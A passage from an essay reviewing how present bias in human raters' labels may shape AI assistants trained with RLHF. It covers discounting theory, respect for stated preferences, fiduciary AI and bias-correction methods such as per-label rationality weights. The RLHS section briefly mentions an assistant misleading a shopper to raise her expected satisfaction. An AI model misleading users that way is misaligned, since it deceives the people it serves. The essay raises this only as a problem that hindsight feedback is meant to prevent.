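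So uncertain risk explains the hyperbolic shape but not the reversal. This distinction affects how experiments should be read. In a typical test for reversals, as Schultheis and colleagues describe it, someone chooses between a smaller sum today and a larger one tomorrow, and then between the same sums 365 and 366 days from now. A person who is unsure of the risk can reasonably take the smaller sum in the first choice and wait for the larger one in the second. Her preference reverses only if she refuses to wait when day 365 arrives. Likewise, a rater who favours the 100 dollars today but the 110 when both payments are a month away might be right both times, and a developer who "corrected" the first label could be removing a sound judgment about risk.

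### Other reasons to take the money now

Risk would have to be very high to explain all of this discounting. With k = 1, half of all promised rewards would have to vanish on the first day. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) report in *Why wait?* that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than the rates researchers observe in humans and animals. They look for the rest of the explanation in how rewards themselves change.

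Their rule is to wait as long as the reward's proportional growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and to take the reward when the two rates are equal. In one of their examples, a reward grows by the same amount every period, and the person discounts exponentially at a rate of 0.05. Waiting five periods is worthwhile only if the reward grows by at least 28%. It grows by 33% between periods 15 and 20, so she waits, but by only 25% between periods 20 and 25, so she takes it at period 20. Someone who ignored the falling growth rate might conclude that she had become more impatient, although her discounting never changed.

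Poverty can have a similar effect. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, people close to the minimum they need to live on can barely save, and standard methods would assign them a very high discount rate even if they cared about the future as much as anyone else. Suppose a rater who is short of rent money prefers advice to take a smaller payment today rather than a larger one later. A correction based on her choices could treat her need as a bias, and an assistant trained on the result might tell other people in her position to wait for money they need now.

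Tannira and Bettencourt describe present-oriented behaviour in such circumstances as rational rather than a defect of character. Their models show that this is possible, but not how often it explains what people do. The fit to real behaviour can also depend heavily on the inputs. Their retirement model produces retirement between 62 and 67 only if the death rate at 65 is about 0.007 a year, whereas the usual life tables give 0.01 to 0.016. They also state that they do not derive quasi-hyperbolic present bias. Nor do their models explain the gym-goer's reversal, because the benefit of exercise is fixed and she has no doubt that it will come.

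One can defend even the reversals by appealing to rule-rationality, an idea associated with the game theorist Robert Aumann. It holds that people follow rules that serve them well across many decisions, instead of finding the best act each time. "Take a good thing while you can" might be an excellent rule for someone who is often let down by others, and some defenders think it served our foraging ancestors well. The rule would still sometimes lead to a bad choice, perhaps including the one on Monday evening.

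This argument supports the rule, but the particular choice may still be a mistake. People keep such rules partly because spotting the exceptions takes effort and they may do it badly. An assistant that could identify exceptions reliably and with little effort would weaken that reason for following the rule everywhere. But developers who removed all signs of present bias from the training data would also lose the cases in which the rule gives the right answer. Rule-rationality therefore supports narrow corrections over broad ones, and is only a weak reason to make no corrections at all.

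### A training method based on loss aversion

Some developers have deliberately built a model of human bias into training. In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO, named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses. Raters mark each response as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two responses, which is closer to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users already give.

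For each response, the method calculates r, the logarithm of how much likelier the model in training is to produce it than the model was at the start. It compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of the average of the same quantity over the model's own responses. Training then tries to maximise these values:

desirable response: w1 × logistic(b × (r − z))

undesirable response: w2 × logistic(b × (z − r))

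The constant b controls how quickly the value levels off. Developers can model loss aversion by setting w2 above w1, which makes an undesirable response count for more than a desirable one. The default weights are equal, so the standard version still measures gains and losses from a reference point but doesn't make losses count for more.

Developers can use KTO while assuming very little about which biases are errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend it by its results, and report that it matches or exceeds comparison-based methods for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Those results cannot show whether 7.12 dollars is a sensible price for a mug. KTO also doesn't train an assistant to recommend loss-averse investments, because the gains and losses in its formula concern how likely the model is to give a response, not money. The formula has no term for delay. If the gym-goer gives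 a thumbs-up to being told she can go home, KTO will train the assistant to say so again, as would training with an ordinary reward model.

### Respect for what people say they want

Even if developers could prove that the gym-goer's Monday preference was a mistake, that would not by itself mean they should override it. Infante and colleagues mention a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The parent may be right about the child's health, but the child isn't mistaken in wanting chocolate, because the pleasure is real. Adults who call another adult's choice a mistake can present their interference as helping her get what she wanted anyway. If they don't call it a mistake, they have to admit that they are substituting their judgement for hers.

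Sugden considers it elitist to respect people's preferences only if they fit a theory of rationality. He addresses citizens deciding what they want from their institutions, rather than a planner deciding what is good for them. A thirty-year-old choosing a pension can want a larger one without knowing whether she will spend it at seventy on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs. A financial adviser can help her get it without judging any of those plans. An assistant could serve its user in the same way, and the user might want it to follow her choices even though she knows they vary with her mood.

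Arguing with someone also differs from managing her. Infante and colleagues quote Hausman and Brynn Welch's view that rational persuasion respects a person's control over her decisions, while exploiting flaws in her reasoning risks bypassing her will. The kind of assistant Russell prefers only explains the consequences, which leaves the gym-goer free to disagree. If developers instead adjust the reward model so that the assistant never tells her that resting is fine, she may never find out that they decided this for her.

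Sunstein objects that what matters most is welfare, by which he means the kinds of lives people are able to have, and that a choice isn't justified just because it is voluntary. He and Thaler also argue that influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter. They are right, and developers can't avoid influencing users either, because an assistant has to mention something first. This doesn't entitle developers to use their influence for whatever they think best, but it does expose a gap in the argument from respect. If the order of the options determines which one a user wants, an instruction to follow her wants doesn't settle what the assistant should mention first.

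The argument also applies better to users than to paid raters. When a user rates advice about her own evening, developers who keep her rating respect her choice about her own life. A paid rater who prefers the same advice for a stranger is judging for someone else, and keeping that label may impose the rater's present bias on users who never agreed to it.

Respecting a person's wishes is hardest when she makes incompatible requests about her own life. Suppose that on Sunday a gym-goer asks the assistant to hold her to a contract that penalises leaving early, and on Monday she asks it to help her get out. Whether the assistant helps or refuses, it overrides one of her requests. Respect for her wishes can settle the matter only if one request has more authority than the other, and the gym-goer herself has the best claim to decide which does, when she considers both together.

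## The case for letting a person's considered judgement decide

One way to settle the conflict between the gym-goer's two requests is to let her think about both and say which one she rejects. On this view, neither Sunday's request nor Monday's has authority just because she made it, and a developer's theory of rational choice has no authority either. A pattern in her choices is an error only if she would reject it after learning the relevant facts and thinking about them. If she would stand by it, developers should treat it as a preference, even if it makes her inconsistent.

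The same behaviour can be a mistake for one person and a preference for another. Suppose two men smoke a packet a day. One wishes his craving didn't control him, while the other is content to smoke. The first man has a second-order preference, a preference about which of his desires to act on, and it goes against his smoking. Philosophers associate this idea with Harry Frankfurt. A developer couldn't tell the two men apart by their cigarette purchases, and would have to ask them how they feel about smoking.

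The idea also helps distinguish whether the gym-goer who goes home on Monday evening has changed her mind. She has if she now believes she was too hard on herself on Sunday. But she may instead wish she still wanted to follow her plan, and so reject her choice even as she makes it. Second-order preferences can go wrong too. For example, someone may be ashamed of wanting to rest only because his friends admire people who never do. This is a reason to ask what people would endorse under better conditions than their current ones.

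### What people would want if they knew more

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the most ambitious version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him. He would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wishes he were.

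The last condition involves second-order preferences. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to stop hating anyone. Yudkowsky excludes the killing from Fred's volition because a Fred who hated less would be horrified by it. Before working out what Fred wants overall, the procedure would check whether he wants a particular desire to count.

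The full proposal is a goal for a superintelligent AI, which would act on whatever humanity's extrapolated wishes had in common. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the 2004 version obsolete almost immediately. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, warns against trying it with the first advanced AI. But parts of the original essay apply to a single user of an ordinary assistant.

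Yudkowsky calls a volition muddled when it contradicts itself. His example is someone who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't. The gym-goer's volition is similarly muddled if she would resent an assistant that held her to her plan and later blame one that let her off.

Yudkowsky also measures how far an extrapolation goes by how hard it would be to explain to the person today. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. At a long distance, he would not understand his own extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of running one another's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should let him decide.

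Yudkowsky doesn't apply this limit to a genie. He thinks a genie that explained why Fred's wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway would be hard to distinguish from a murderer. Few requests to an assistant are that dangerous, and going home from the gym certainly isn't, so the limit for friends seems the better guide here. Even a superintelligence, in his view, should need much stronger evidence to steer people towards something specific than to warn them that they will regret something. By that standard, an assistant could tell the gym-goer that she will probably wish she had exercised, even if its evidence is too weak to justify making her do it.

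### Leaving conflicting choices unranked

Predicting what someone would want after reflection requires a theory of her mind. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid needing one by using only her choices. Their rule ranks x above y if, in the situations that count, she never chooses y when x is available. A situation includes the options and the conditions of choice, such as which option is the default or when she decides.

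The gym-goer chooses to exercise before buying a membership, but chooses to go home after buying it. She has chosen each option once when the other was available, so the rule doesn't rank either above the other.

The rule also ranks not buying a membership above buying one and leaving, because a gym-goer who foresees her own behaviour will never pay for a membership just to go home. An assistant that followed the rule could therefore warn her against a membership she won't use. A naive gym-goer does pay and then leave, but only because she mispredicted what she would do, which is a good reason to disregard that choice.

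Bernheim and Rangel describe two responses to a person reversing an earlier choice. Some people would trust the earlier choice, because the person made it at a distance from the experience and so avoided whatever causes lapses of self-control. Others would trust the later one, because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel argue that we can't tell which position is right from choices alone.

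Treating exercise chosen on Sunday and exercise chosen on Monday as different goods does not help either. It would make her consistent, but if an adviser then decided for her, the good would become exercise chosen by an adviser. She has never made a choice about that, so her choices could no longer guide the adviser.

The rule never ranks options in a circle, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule that always respects choice can rank more of them. It can still leave many options unranked. Suppose a quasi-hyperbolic discounter has a present-bias factor of 0.95 per day and otherwise barely discounts. Offered a straight choice today, she would give up an immediate reward for one in 30 days that was about 5% better. But the rule ranks the later reward higher only if it is about 4.7 times as good (1/0.95^30). Below that threshold, under some arrangements of her choices, she would expect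 to give in to temptation on one of the days between, and so would take the immediate reward. Bernheim and Rangel accept that in such cases their criterion may help with brief procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

They allow analysts to narrow the set of choices that count, provided the analysts disclose and justify the narrowing. A considered judgement could be a justification. If the gym-goer disowned Monday's choice on reflection, developers could leave it out, and exercise would then rank above going home. The rule would then use a kind of evidence that choices don't provide.

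### Norms for a good assistant

An assistant has to respond to the gym-goer even when her preferences don't settle how it should. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should stop treating preferences as the target. They point out that it is unclear what alignment with someone means once her preferences change or conflict between contexts. They also deny that a rational person must have the globally consistent preferences that standard decision theory requires, and they note that the theory provides no standard for which preferences are acceptable. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and what an AI system should learn is closer to those reasons and values.

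"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards for that task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. Someone who hires a personal trainer expects the trainer to object when she tries to leave early, but she would be annoyed if the receptionist did. An AI assistant's role could likewise determine how strongly it should object to a user's choice.

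In training, this would mean asking raters which response a good assistant would give, rather than which response they prefer, so that they judge by a standard instead of applying their own impatience. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current practice for confusing judgements about a particular norm with people's preferences all things considered. A rater might like being told to go home and still think that a good assistant would first mention the plan.

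The proposal moves some authority from the individual to a group, and the group may disagree. Some people want an assistant that nags them, and others would switch it off. A norm could allow for this by requiring the assistant to ask each user how firmly to hold her to her plans. The norm would still have to specify whether she can change that setting on Monday evening.

### A loyal adviser and a machine that proposes

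Lawyers already have a model for serving someone who can't supervise every decision. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, trustee or financial adviser, has a legal duty of loyalty and care to the person who relies on them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes how developers could build systems that meet such duties. Its checklist begins with the system's social context and whom it serves, then covers how to assess those people's interests, including whether and how much to discount their future rewards.

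Courts and scholars interpret a fiduciary's loyalty in two ways. Under the obedience model, the fiduciary follows the client's directions. Under the best-interests model, the fiduciary has more discretion but must use it for the client's benefit. Benthall and Shekman favour the best-interests model for AI, because users' instructions to a complex system are always incomplete and the system's design may have manipulated users into giving them. They imagine a social media company that defends an addictive product by claiming that heavy use shows what users want. A court that considered research on addiction might find the company negligent for relying on heavy use as evidence.

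The best-interests model leads to a much more contentious claim about discounting. Benthall and Shekman report Julia Puaschunder's argument that a fiduciary handling people's data may have a duty to correct their time inconsistency, and to be more rational or even more patient than they are. Benthall and Shekman are more cautious, and think correcting inconsistency may be a useful role for a fiduciary acting as an adviser. They suggest that a system could learn a client's rewards under one assumption about her patience, then make recommendations using the same rewards but assuming greater patience.

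Correcting a person's inconsistency is different from correcting her discount rate. Suppose a client discounts exponentially by 10% a year and can have 100 dollars now or 150 in five years. The later sum is worth about 89 dollars to her now, so she takes the 100. An adviser that assumed a rate of 5% would value the later sum at about 116 dollars and recommend waiting. Because the client discounts exponentially, she has no time-inconsistency to correct. If she considered the advice and rejected it, the view that a person's considered judgement should decide would support her choice.

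A fiduciary standard can also replace a client's judgement with that of an average person. Trustees in many American states must follow accepted investment theory, and Benthall and Shekman note that a trustee might not have to sell shares in companies that a beneficiary objects to politically. Developers could easily follow a similar rule about patience, but it would ignore what each user thinks about her own choices.

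Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, use "centaur" to mean a human and a machine that act as one decision-maker. At every step the machine proposes an action, and the human either accepts it or overrides it and incurs a penalty. Their example is a version of the doughnut problem from Evans and colleagues. A hungry passenger asks a self-driving car to take her to a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where she will give in to temptation.

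The simulated human discounts hyperbolically. She compares her own best action with the machine's and overrides only if hers is better by enough to justify intervening. She also assumes that the machine will do what she wants from the next step onward, so she sees a small detour as a harmless one-off. The machine infers from her overrides how steeply she discounts and how much better her action must be before she intervenes.

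| Cost of overriding | Result with a steep discounter |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 or less | She overrides whenever she disagrees, and eats the doughnut |
| Between 0.21 and 0.4 | She rejects the direct route but accepts a detour two steps longer, and reaches the vegan restaurant |
| Higher | She lets the machine take the direct route |

In the middle case, the machine first tries the direct route, the human overrides it, and the machine takes the detour in later episodes. Çelikok and colleagues report a drastic improvement in the human's results, but they measure results by the undiscounted sum of rewards, so they decided in advance that the doughnut was the mistake. They also ran the experiment only with simulated humans, so they couldn't ask anyone afterwards whether they were grateful.

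The machine can't block any route, so in that sense the passenger is in charge. But she will accept a detour when resisting isn't worth the trouble, whether or not she agrees with it. If a company made the override button harder to find, she would accept more detours without having changed her mind. If anything makes the arrangement respectful, it is that she asked for help with eating healthily. Çelikok and colleagues suggest that future versions could explain their predictions, which would let her judge the detour on its merits.

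### Whose reflection counts

The passenger asked for help before she was near the shop, just as the gym-goer makes her plan on Sunday. Critics can object that people tend to reflect at calm moments, when they will naturally side with the plan. The gym-goer plans before the effort begins and looks back once it is over and only the benefit remains, so both times she judges the exercise without having to do it. She feels the full effort only on Monday evening, and the procedure is likely to discount her opinion then as temptation.

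Part of this objection can be answered. Distance need not make her underestimate the effort, since she can know on Sunday exactly how hard the exercise will be and still prefer to do it. If she tends to forget how unpleasant it is, an assistant could remind her of what she said last Monday. But a critic may accept that her forecast is accurate and still think effort should count for more when it is immediate. More information won't settle that disagreement, because it is about whether timing matters in itself.

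A more cautious version of the view would apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule to the gym-goer's judgements instead of her choices, and count her Monday preference as an error only if she disowns it on Monday as well. Many people who give in to temptation would meet this condition, such as a smoker who wishes he weren't lighting the cigarette in his hand. If the gym-goer has heard the case for exercising and sincerely rejects it on Monday, her preferences stay unranked and the assistant has to rely on a norm for its role. This version corrects fewer reversals, but it doesn't let her planning self alone decide which preference is the error.

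Reflection can also go wrong without any conflict between selves. Fred's story about protecting people from Steve was a rationalisation, and a cleverer Fred might have invented a more convincing one. Defenders can reply that people discover rationalisations by reflecting further, and that a developer who calls someone's reflection biased relies on reflection too. That is a fair reply to anyone who would abandon reflection altogether, but it doesn't show that a few minutes' thought on a particular evening is reliable.

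The way someone asks can matter as much as the timing. Arbital discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help her is to work out what she would ask for if she learned that her preferences were circular. If her answer would vary wildly depending on how this was explained, Arbital recommends falling back on what she would choose from all three, what she would enjoy most, or simply letting her pick. These fallbacks work less well for the gym-goer. She would still choose differently on Sunday and on Monday if given every option at once, and letting her pick would require deciding when she should do so. To measure her enjoyment, developers would have to decide how to weigh an unpleasant hour against months of better health.

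An assistant that leads the conversation could shape the judgement it then follows. The same tired person may give different answers to "Do you want to give up on your goal?" and "Do you want to be kinder to yourself tonight?" Developers could word the question in several ways and accept only answers that stay the same. How often answers stay the same is partly an empirical question, which researchers can study by showing people their own inconsistent choices.

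Few raters will reflect like this on every label, so developers would have to predict most considered judgements, and those predictions could reintroduce the theory of rationality that the view was meant to exclude. Feedback given after the outcome would supply some of the missing information, but it would not make raters reconsider a preference reversal. Yudkowsky's limit for friends offers some protection, because developers would correct a label only where they expected the rater to agree readily. They could test that expectation by showing a sample of raters the corrections to their own labels, and restore the originals where raters objected.

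## Whether raters' biases reach trained models, and whether training can remove them

Correcting raters' labels matters only if the biases in them change what trained models do. To show this for present bias, researchers would have to find the bias in a model's behaviour and trace it to the raters' comparisons, because a language model could also have learned it from forums and advice columns during pretraining. There is plenty of evidence that language models show human-like biases, but only a little of it concerns discounting, and none of the studies below isolates raters as the cause.

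### Biases in what models choose

For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Simon Malberg and colleagues started with a list of 188 biases and wrote tests for 30 that management researchers often discuss, including hyperbolic discounting. Each test casts a model as a manager, such as one deciding whether to move a drug to Phase 3 trials, and asks a question in two versions, a neutral control and a treatment with an addition meant to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, both versions ask how much of a budget to allocate, but the treatment first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. The researchers ran 30,000 such tests on 20 models in 2024 and found each of the 30 biases in at least some of them.

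In its simplest form, the bias score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. A model that answers 5 on a seven-point scale to one version and 3 to the other scores 2/5 = 0.4. The score is positive if the difference is in the direction the bias predicts. Neither answer is right or wrong by itself, and a score of zero means only that the added wording did not change the answer. A score like this measures inconsistency and does not detect steady impatience. If the two versions offered the same sums of money and differed only in how far away both dates were, a model that never waited for the larger sum would score zero, as would one that always waited.

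Biases are still common in more recent models. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tests 45 models for eight biases, using 220 scenarios written by psychologists, and finds behaviour consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations. These figures don't identify where the behaviour comes from.

In *CogBias* (2026), a more recent paper, three models averaged 42.8% accuracy on hyperbolic-discounting questions in the condition labelled "biased" and 21.8% in the one labelled "neutral", the largest drop for any of the paper's judgement biases. *CogBias* interprets the drop as debiasing instructions backfiring, and suggests that they may interfere with valid heuristics about time and money. That is plausible, since taking the sooner reward is sometimes sensible, and a model told to guard against impatience might stop recommending it. But the result comes from only three models and concerns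 instructions in a prompt, which may work differently from changes to training.

### Where the biases come from

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then usually fine-tune it on example requests with good responses, which is called instruction tuning, before training it on raters' comparisons. A bias common in human writing could therefore enter a model before any rater has seen its output.

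In 2024, Itay Itzhak and co-authors found that instruction-tuned models often had stronger biases than the pretrained models they were built from, which suggested that the later training was responsible. A follow-up study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), suggested that the source was pretraining instead. It compared OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two models with public training data. Instruction tuning had changed their biases differently. For example, the certainty effect, a tendency to overvalue sure outcomes, rose from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 but fell from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo.

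The researchers then trained each pretrained model on the other's instruction data as well as its own, using three random seeds for each combination. They scored the results on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg's benchmark. Models had more similar patterns of bias when they shared a pretrained starting point than when they shared instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main source of the biases. Versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets supported the same conclusion.

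This is good evidence that pretraining largely determines a model's overall pattern of bias, but individual biases can still change a great deal afterwards. In OLMo, one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, rose from 0.00 to 0.53 with tuning. Hyperbolic discounting is only one of the 32 numbers in the overall pattern, so it could depend on later training even if most biases don't. OLMo and T5 also differ in both design and the text they learned from, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Most importantly for RLHF, Itzhak and colleagues swapped written examples between models, not raters' comparisons.

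Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. Horter and colleagues cite this paper among the evidence that models acquire biases during fine-tuning. The paper is about moral choices, so we can't tell from it whether the same happens with choices about when to take a reward.

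An experiment could test whether raters' present bias reaches a trained model. Researchers would train two copies of one instruction-tuned model with RLHF on the same pairs of responses. One copy would use labels from raters whose own choices show strong present bias, and the other would use labels from raters whose choices show little. If the two copies then gave different advice about saving or exercise, the raters would be the likely cause.

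### How a small shift in the labels could grow

Until someone runs such an experiment, the case that raters' biases reach trained models depends mostly on how RLHF works. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through the arithmetic for a different bias. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from disturbing material, may come to prefer responses that validate a user's feelings immediately and delay advice.

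Suppose a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the validating response by delta. The average probability then rises by f × delta. If f is 0.2 and delta is 0.15, the rise is three percentage points, so a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47. A reward model that fits the new split exactly scores the validating response higher by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

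The final training step can magnify this advantage. Developers usually penalise an assistant for moving too far from the model it started as. With a penalty of strength lambda, ideal training multiplies the odds of the validating response by exp(0.12/lambda). The odds rise by about 13% when lambda is 1, but more than triple when lambda is 0.1, even though the labels shifted by only three points.

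Hiring more raters would not remove the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters working in groups of 200 under shared conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. But even 1,000 independent raters would leave the average three points too high.

The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the whole account as a hypothesis to test. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation. Testing one of their main predictions, that the preference for validation grows with exposure, requires data that only companies hold. They don't discuss time preferences, but the same arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share, including present bias. Their idea that one rater may judge differently in different states also describes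 the gym-goer better than the usual assumption of a single fixed preference does.

### One rationality parameter for every label

The simplest remedy is to lower beta, the rationality parameter, so that the reward model relies less on each choice. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues tested this in 2022 with simulated people who moved around a grid of coloured squares. They fitted beta to behaviour with known goals, then used it to infer unknown goals. They simulated myopia by lowering the discount factor gamma, which makes a person impatient but not time-inconsistent, because the discounting is still exponential.

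When myopic people demonstrated routes, fitting beta gave better results than using the default value of 1, but often much worse results than a method that knew the true form of the bias. Fitting beta didn't help at all with simulated people who were too optimistic. In a small study with seven real users, it improved what the researchers could learn from demonstrations, which the controls made difficult to give. It made little difference to what they could learn from comparisons, the kind of feedback that RLHF uses, because the users answered those almost perfectly.

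More data of the same kind would not have fixed the method's failure when the discount factor, gamma, was 0.1. Someone with this discount factor gives a reward two steps away only 1% of its weight, so she acts almost the same whether she wants it a lot or hardly at all. The standard choice rule could describe this behaviour closely, but nearly every set of goals the researchers considered explained it equally well.

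Ghosal and colleagues also found that setting beta too high is worse than setting it too low. Suppose someone picks an option that she values 2 units less than the alternative. With beta at 1, the standard rule gives this slip a probability of 12%. With beta at 5, the probability is about 0.005%, so a single slip becomes near-proof that she preferred the option she picked. A low beta avoids this overconfidence, but it also weakens the evidence from sound labels, and the learned preferences still follow the biased labels when those are the majority.

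### Weakening the labels that look biased

Horter and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each label its own beta. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the rater's chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

beta = logistic(k × (theta − D))

where theta is the value of D at which beta falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls around that point. The reward model uses this beta in the standard choice rule, so a low value tells it to treat the label as close to a coin flip.

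Suppose k is 10 and theta is 0.5. A label with D at 0.9 gets a beta of logistic(−4), about 0.018, and one with D at 0.1 gets logistic(4), about 0.982. When the reward model scores the two responses equally, the gradient on those scores is therefore about 55 times as large for the second label as for the first.

If a pair has three biased labels and one sound label, the best-fitting scores with beta fixed at 1 put the biased response ahead by log(3), or about 1.1, while those with the adjusted values put the sound response ahead by about 3.6. The method can therefore overturn a biased majority, which a single beta can't do. In their main experiment, Horter and colleagues used a k of 30 and a theta of 0.40, so beta falls sharply from about 0.95 when D is 0.3 to about 0.05 when D is 0.5.

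They tested the method on Malberg's benchmark, leaving out stereotyping because it is a social bias and keeping the other 29 biases, including hyperbolic discounting. For each question, they created some labels favouring the most biased answer and others favouring the least biased one. They used these labels to train a reward model and then an assistant, both based on Mistral-7B. The untuned model gave the least biased answer 42.4% of the time.

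| Biased labels for each sound label | Accuracy with beta fixed at 1 | Accuracy with adjusted beta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When three-quarters of the labels were biased, the assistant trained with a fixed beta gave the biased answer almost every time. Reinforcement learning rewards the response with the higher score, so if most labels consistently favor one kind of answer, the model can learn to give it nearly always. Other fixed values of beta did no better, and neither did random ones. This clearly shows that biased labels can produce a biased model, although the researchers introduced the biases themselves.

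A second model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 45.8% to 60.0% after training with the adjusted beta. On a separate test of truthfulness, the corrected Mistral model did about as well as the untuned one. Horter and colleagues also tried a smaller set of 205 questions about eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and sunk costs. Here the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for fixed values of beta, but its 8.3-point lead over the untuned model could be due to chance, because there were only 21 test questions.

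D should describe the chosen response and not just the situation, because some questions tempt almost everyone, and a rater who resists the temptation provides an especially useful label. When Horter and colleagues let the judge consider only how tempting the question was, accuracy on the smaller set fell to 9.4%, no better than with a fixed beta, compared with 54.6% when D depended on the response. For discounting, this means that developers shouldn't discard every comparison involving an immediate reward, because they would lose the labels from people who were offered one and still preferred to wait.

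Horter's method can reduce a label's weight but cannot reverse the label. If 70 of 100 raters are biased and the judge detects this, the other 30 determine the ranking. If all 100 are biased, the reward model still learns the biased ranking, only more slowly. The method also learns almost nothing from a label whose weight it reduces, whereas Evans and colleagues' algorithm uses a lapse as evidence of what a person wants.

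### How much depends on the judge

The judge in the larger experiment, a version of Mistral-7B, compared two responses and picked the more biased one. Its verdicts on some biases were systematically backwards, so Horter and colleagues gave it 20 examples of each bias with the correct verdicts and reversed its later verdicts where necessary. After this calibration, it was right on 82.2% of pairs.

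The results varied widely between biases. The judge was more than 85% accurate on 21 of them, and for each of these the method improved the assistant's accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed beta. The judge was less than 55% accurate on four, where the gain was at most one point. The overall figure of 67.6% therefore mostly averages near-complete success on some biases with near-complete failure on others, and it can't be read as a success rate for discounting.

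Horter and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's scores until the judge was right only 57% of the time, and found that the adjusted betas still did more good than harm. They recalculated the betas without training new models, so this test is weaker evidence of how an assistant would turn out.

Real raters' biases may be harder to remove, for several reasons. None of the labels came from people, and every question came with an answer that counted as unbiased. The assistant only had to reply "A" or "B", whereas someone asking about her savings would want a paragraph of advice. The training and test questions in the main experiment came from the same benchmark, so the assistant may partly have learned to recognise its style. When Horter and colleagues tested a model trained on the smaller set on anchoring questions from Malberg's benchmark, it scored 44.3%, a modest improvement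 on the untuned model's 37.7%. The models also had only seven or eight billion parameters, very few for a current assistant.

### Why present bias is harder to detect

The judge scores one comparison at a time, but a preference reversal shows up only across two. A rater may prefer advice to take 100 dollars today over advice to wait for 110 tomorrow because she discounts hyperbolically, in which case she might reverse her preference if both payments were a month later. She may also prefer it because she is steadily impatient, doubts that the second payment will come, or needs the money for rent. The label is the same in all four cases. If the judge gave it a high D each time, the method would teach the assistant patience in general, although the rater is inconsistent only in the first case.

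A better judge could look at how the same rater answered when both dates were further away. That would reveal a reversal, but the judge would still have to decide which of the two labels was biased. If it assigned a D of 0.9 to the gym-goer's Monday label and 0.1 to her Sunday label, the assistant would learn to hold her to the plan. With the values swapped, it would learn to let her go home. Either assistant could score highly on a test whose answer key was based on the same choice, so a high score would not show that the choice was right.

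Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that a bias can hide, and they acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for the gambler's fallacy, where probability theory identifies the mistake. But experiments on discounting show only that people reverse their preferences, not which preference was the mistake.

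### Rating advice after its consequences

Developers could change when people give labels instead of deciding which labels to trust. Liang and colleagues' *RLHS* method does this for shopping assistants by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback. They explain why this helps by distinguishing two estimates of the customer's utility, which is the exponentially discounted sum of her rewards. The foresight value is the utility the customer expects after talking to the assistant, given her beliefs at that point, while the hindsight value is the expected utility under a simulator's world model.

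An assistant can raise the foresight value by misleading a shopper about a television, but not the hindsight value, because the simulator predicts what she will get without seeing the conversation. Honest advice still raises the hindsight value if it leads her to a better purchase. The simulator doesn't need to be especially accurate, as long as the assistant can't influence its errors.

In the training experiments, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, stood in for the customer, the simulator and the evaluator. For each of three settings (shops, restaurants and online courses), the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons between conversations for training and 1,000 for validation. They checked the model against people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and its preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten.

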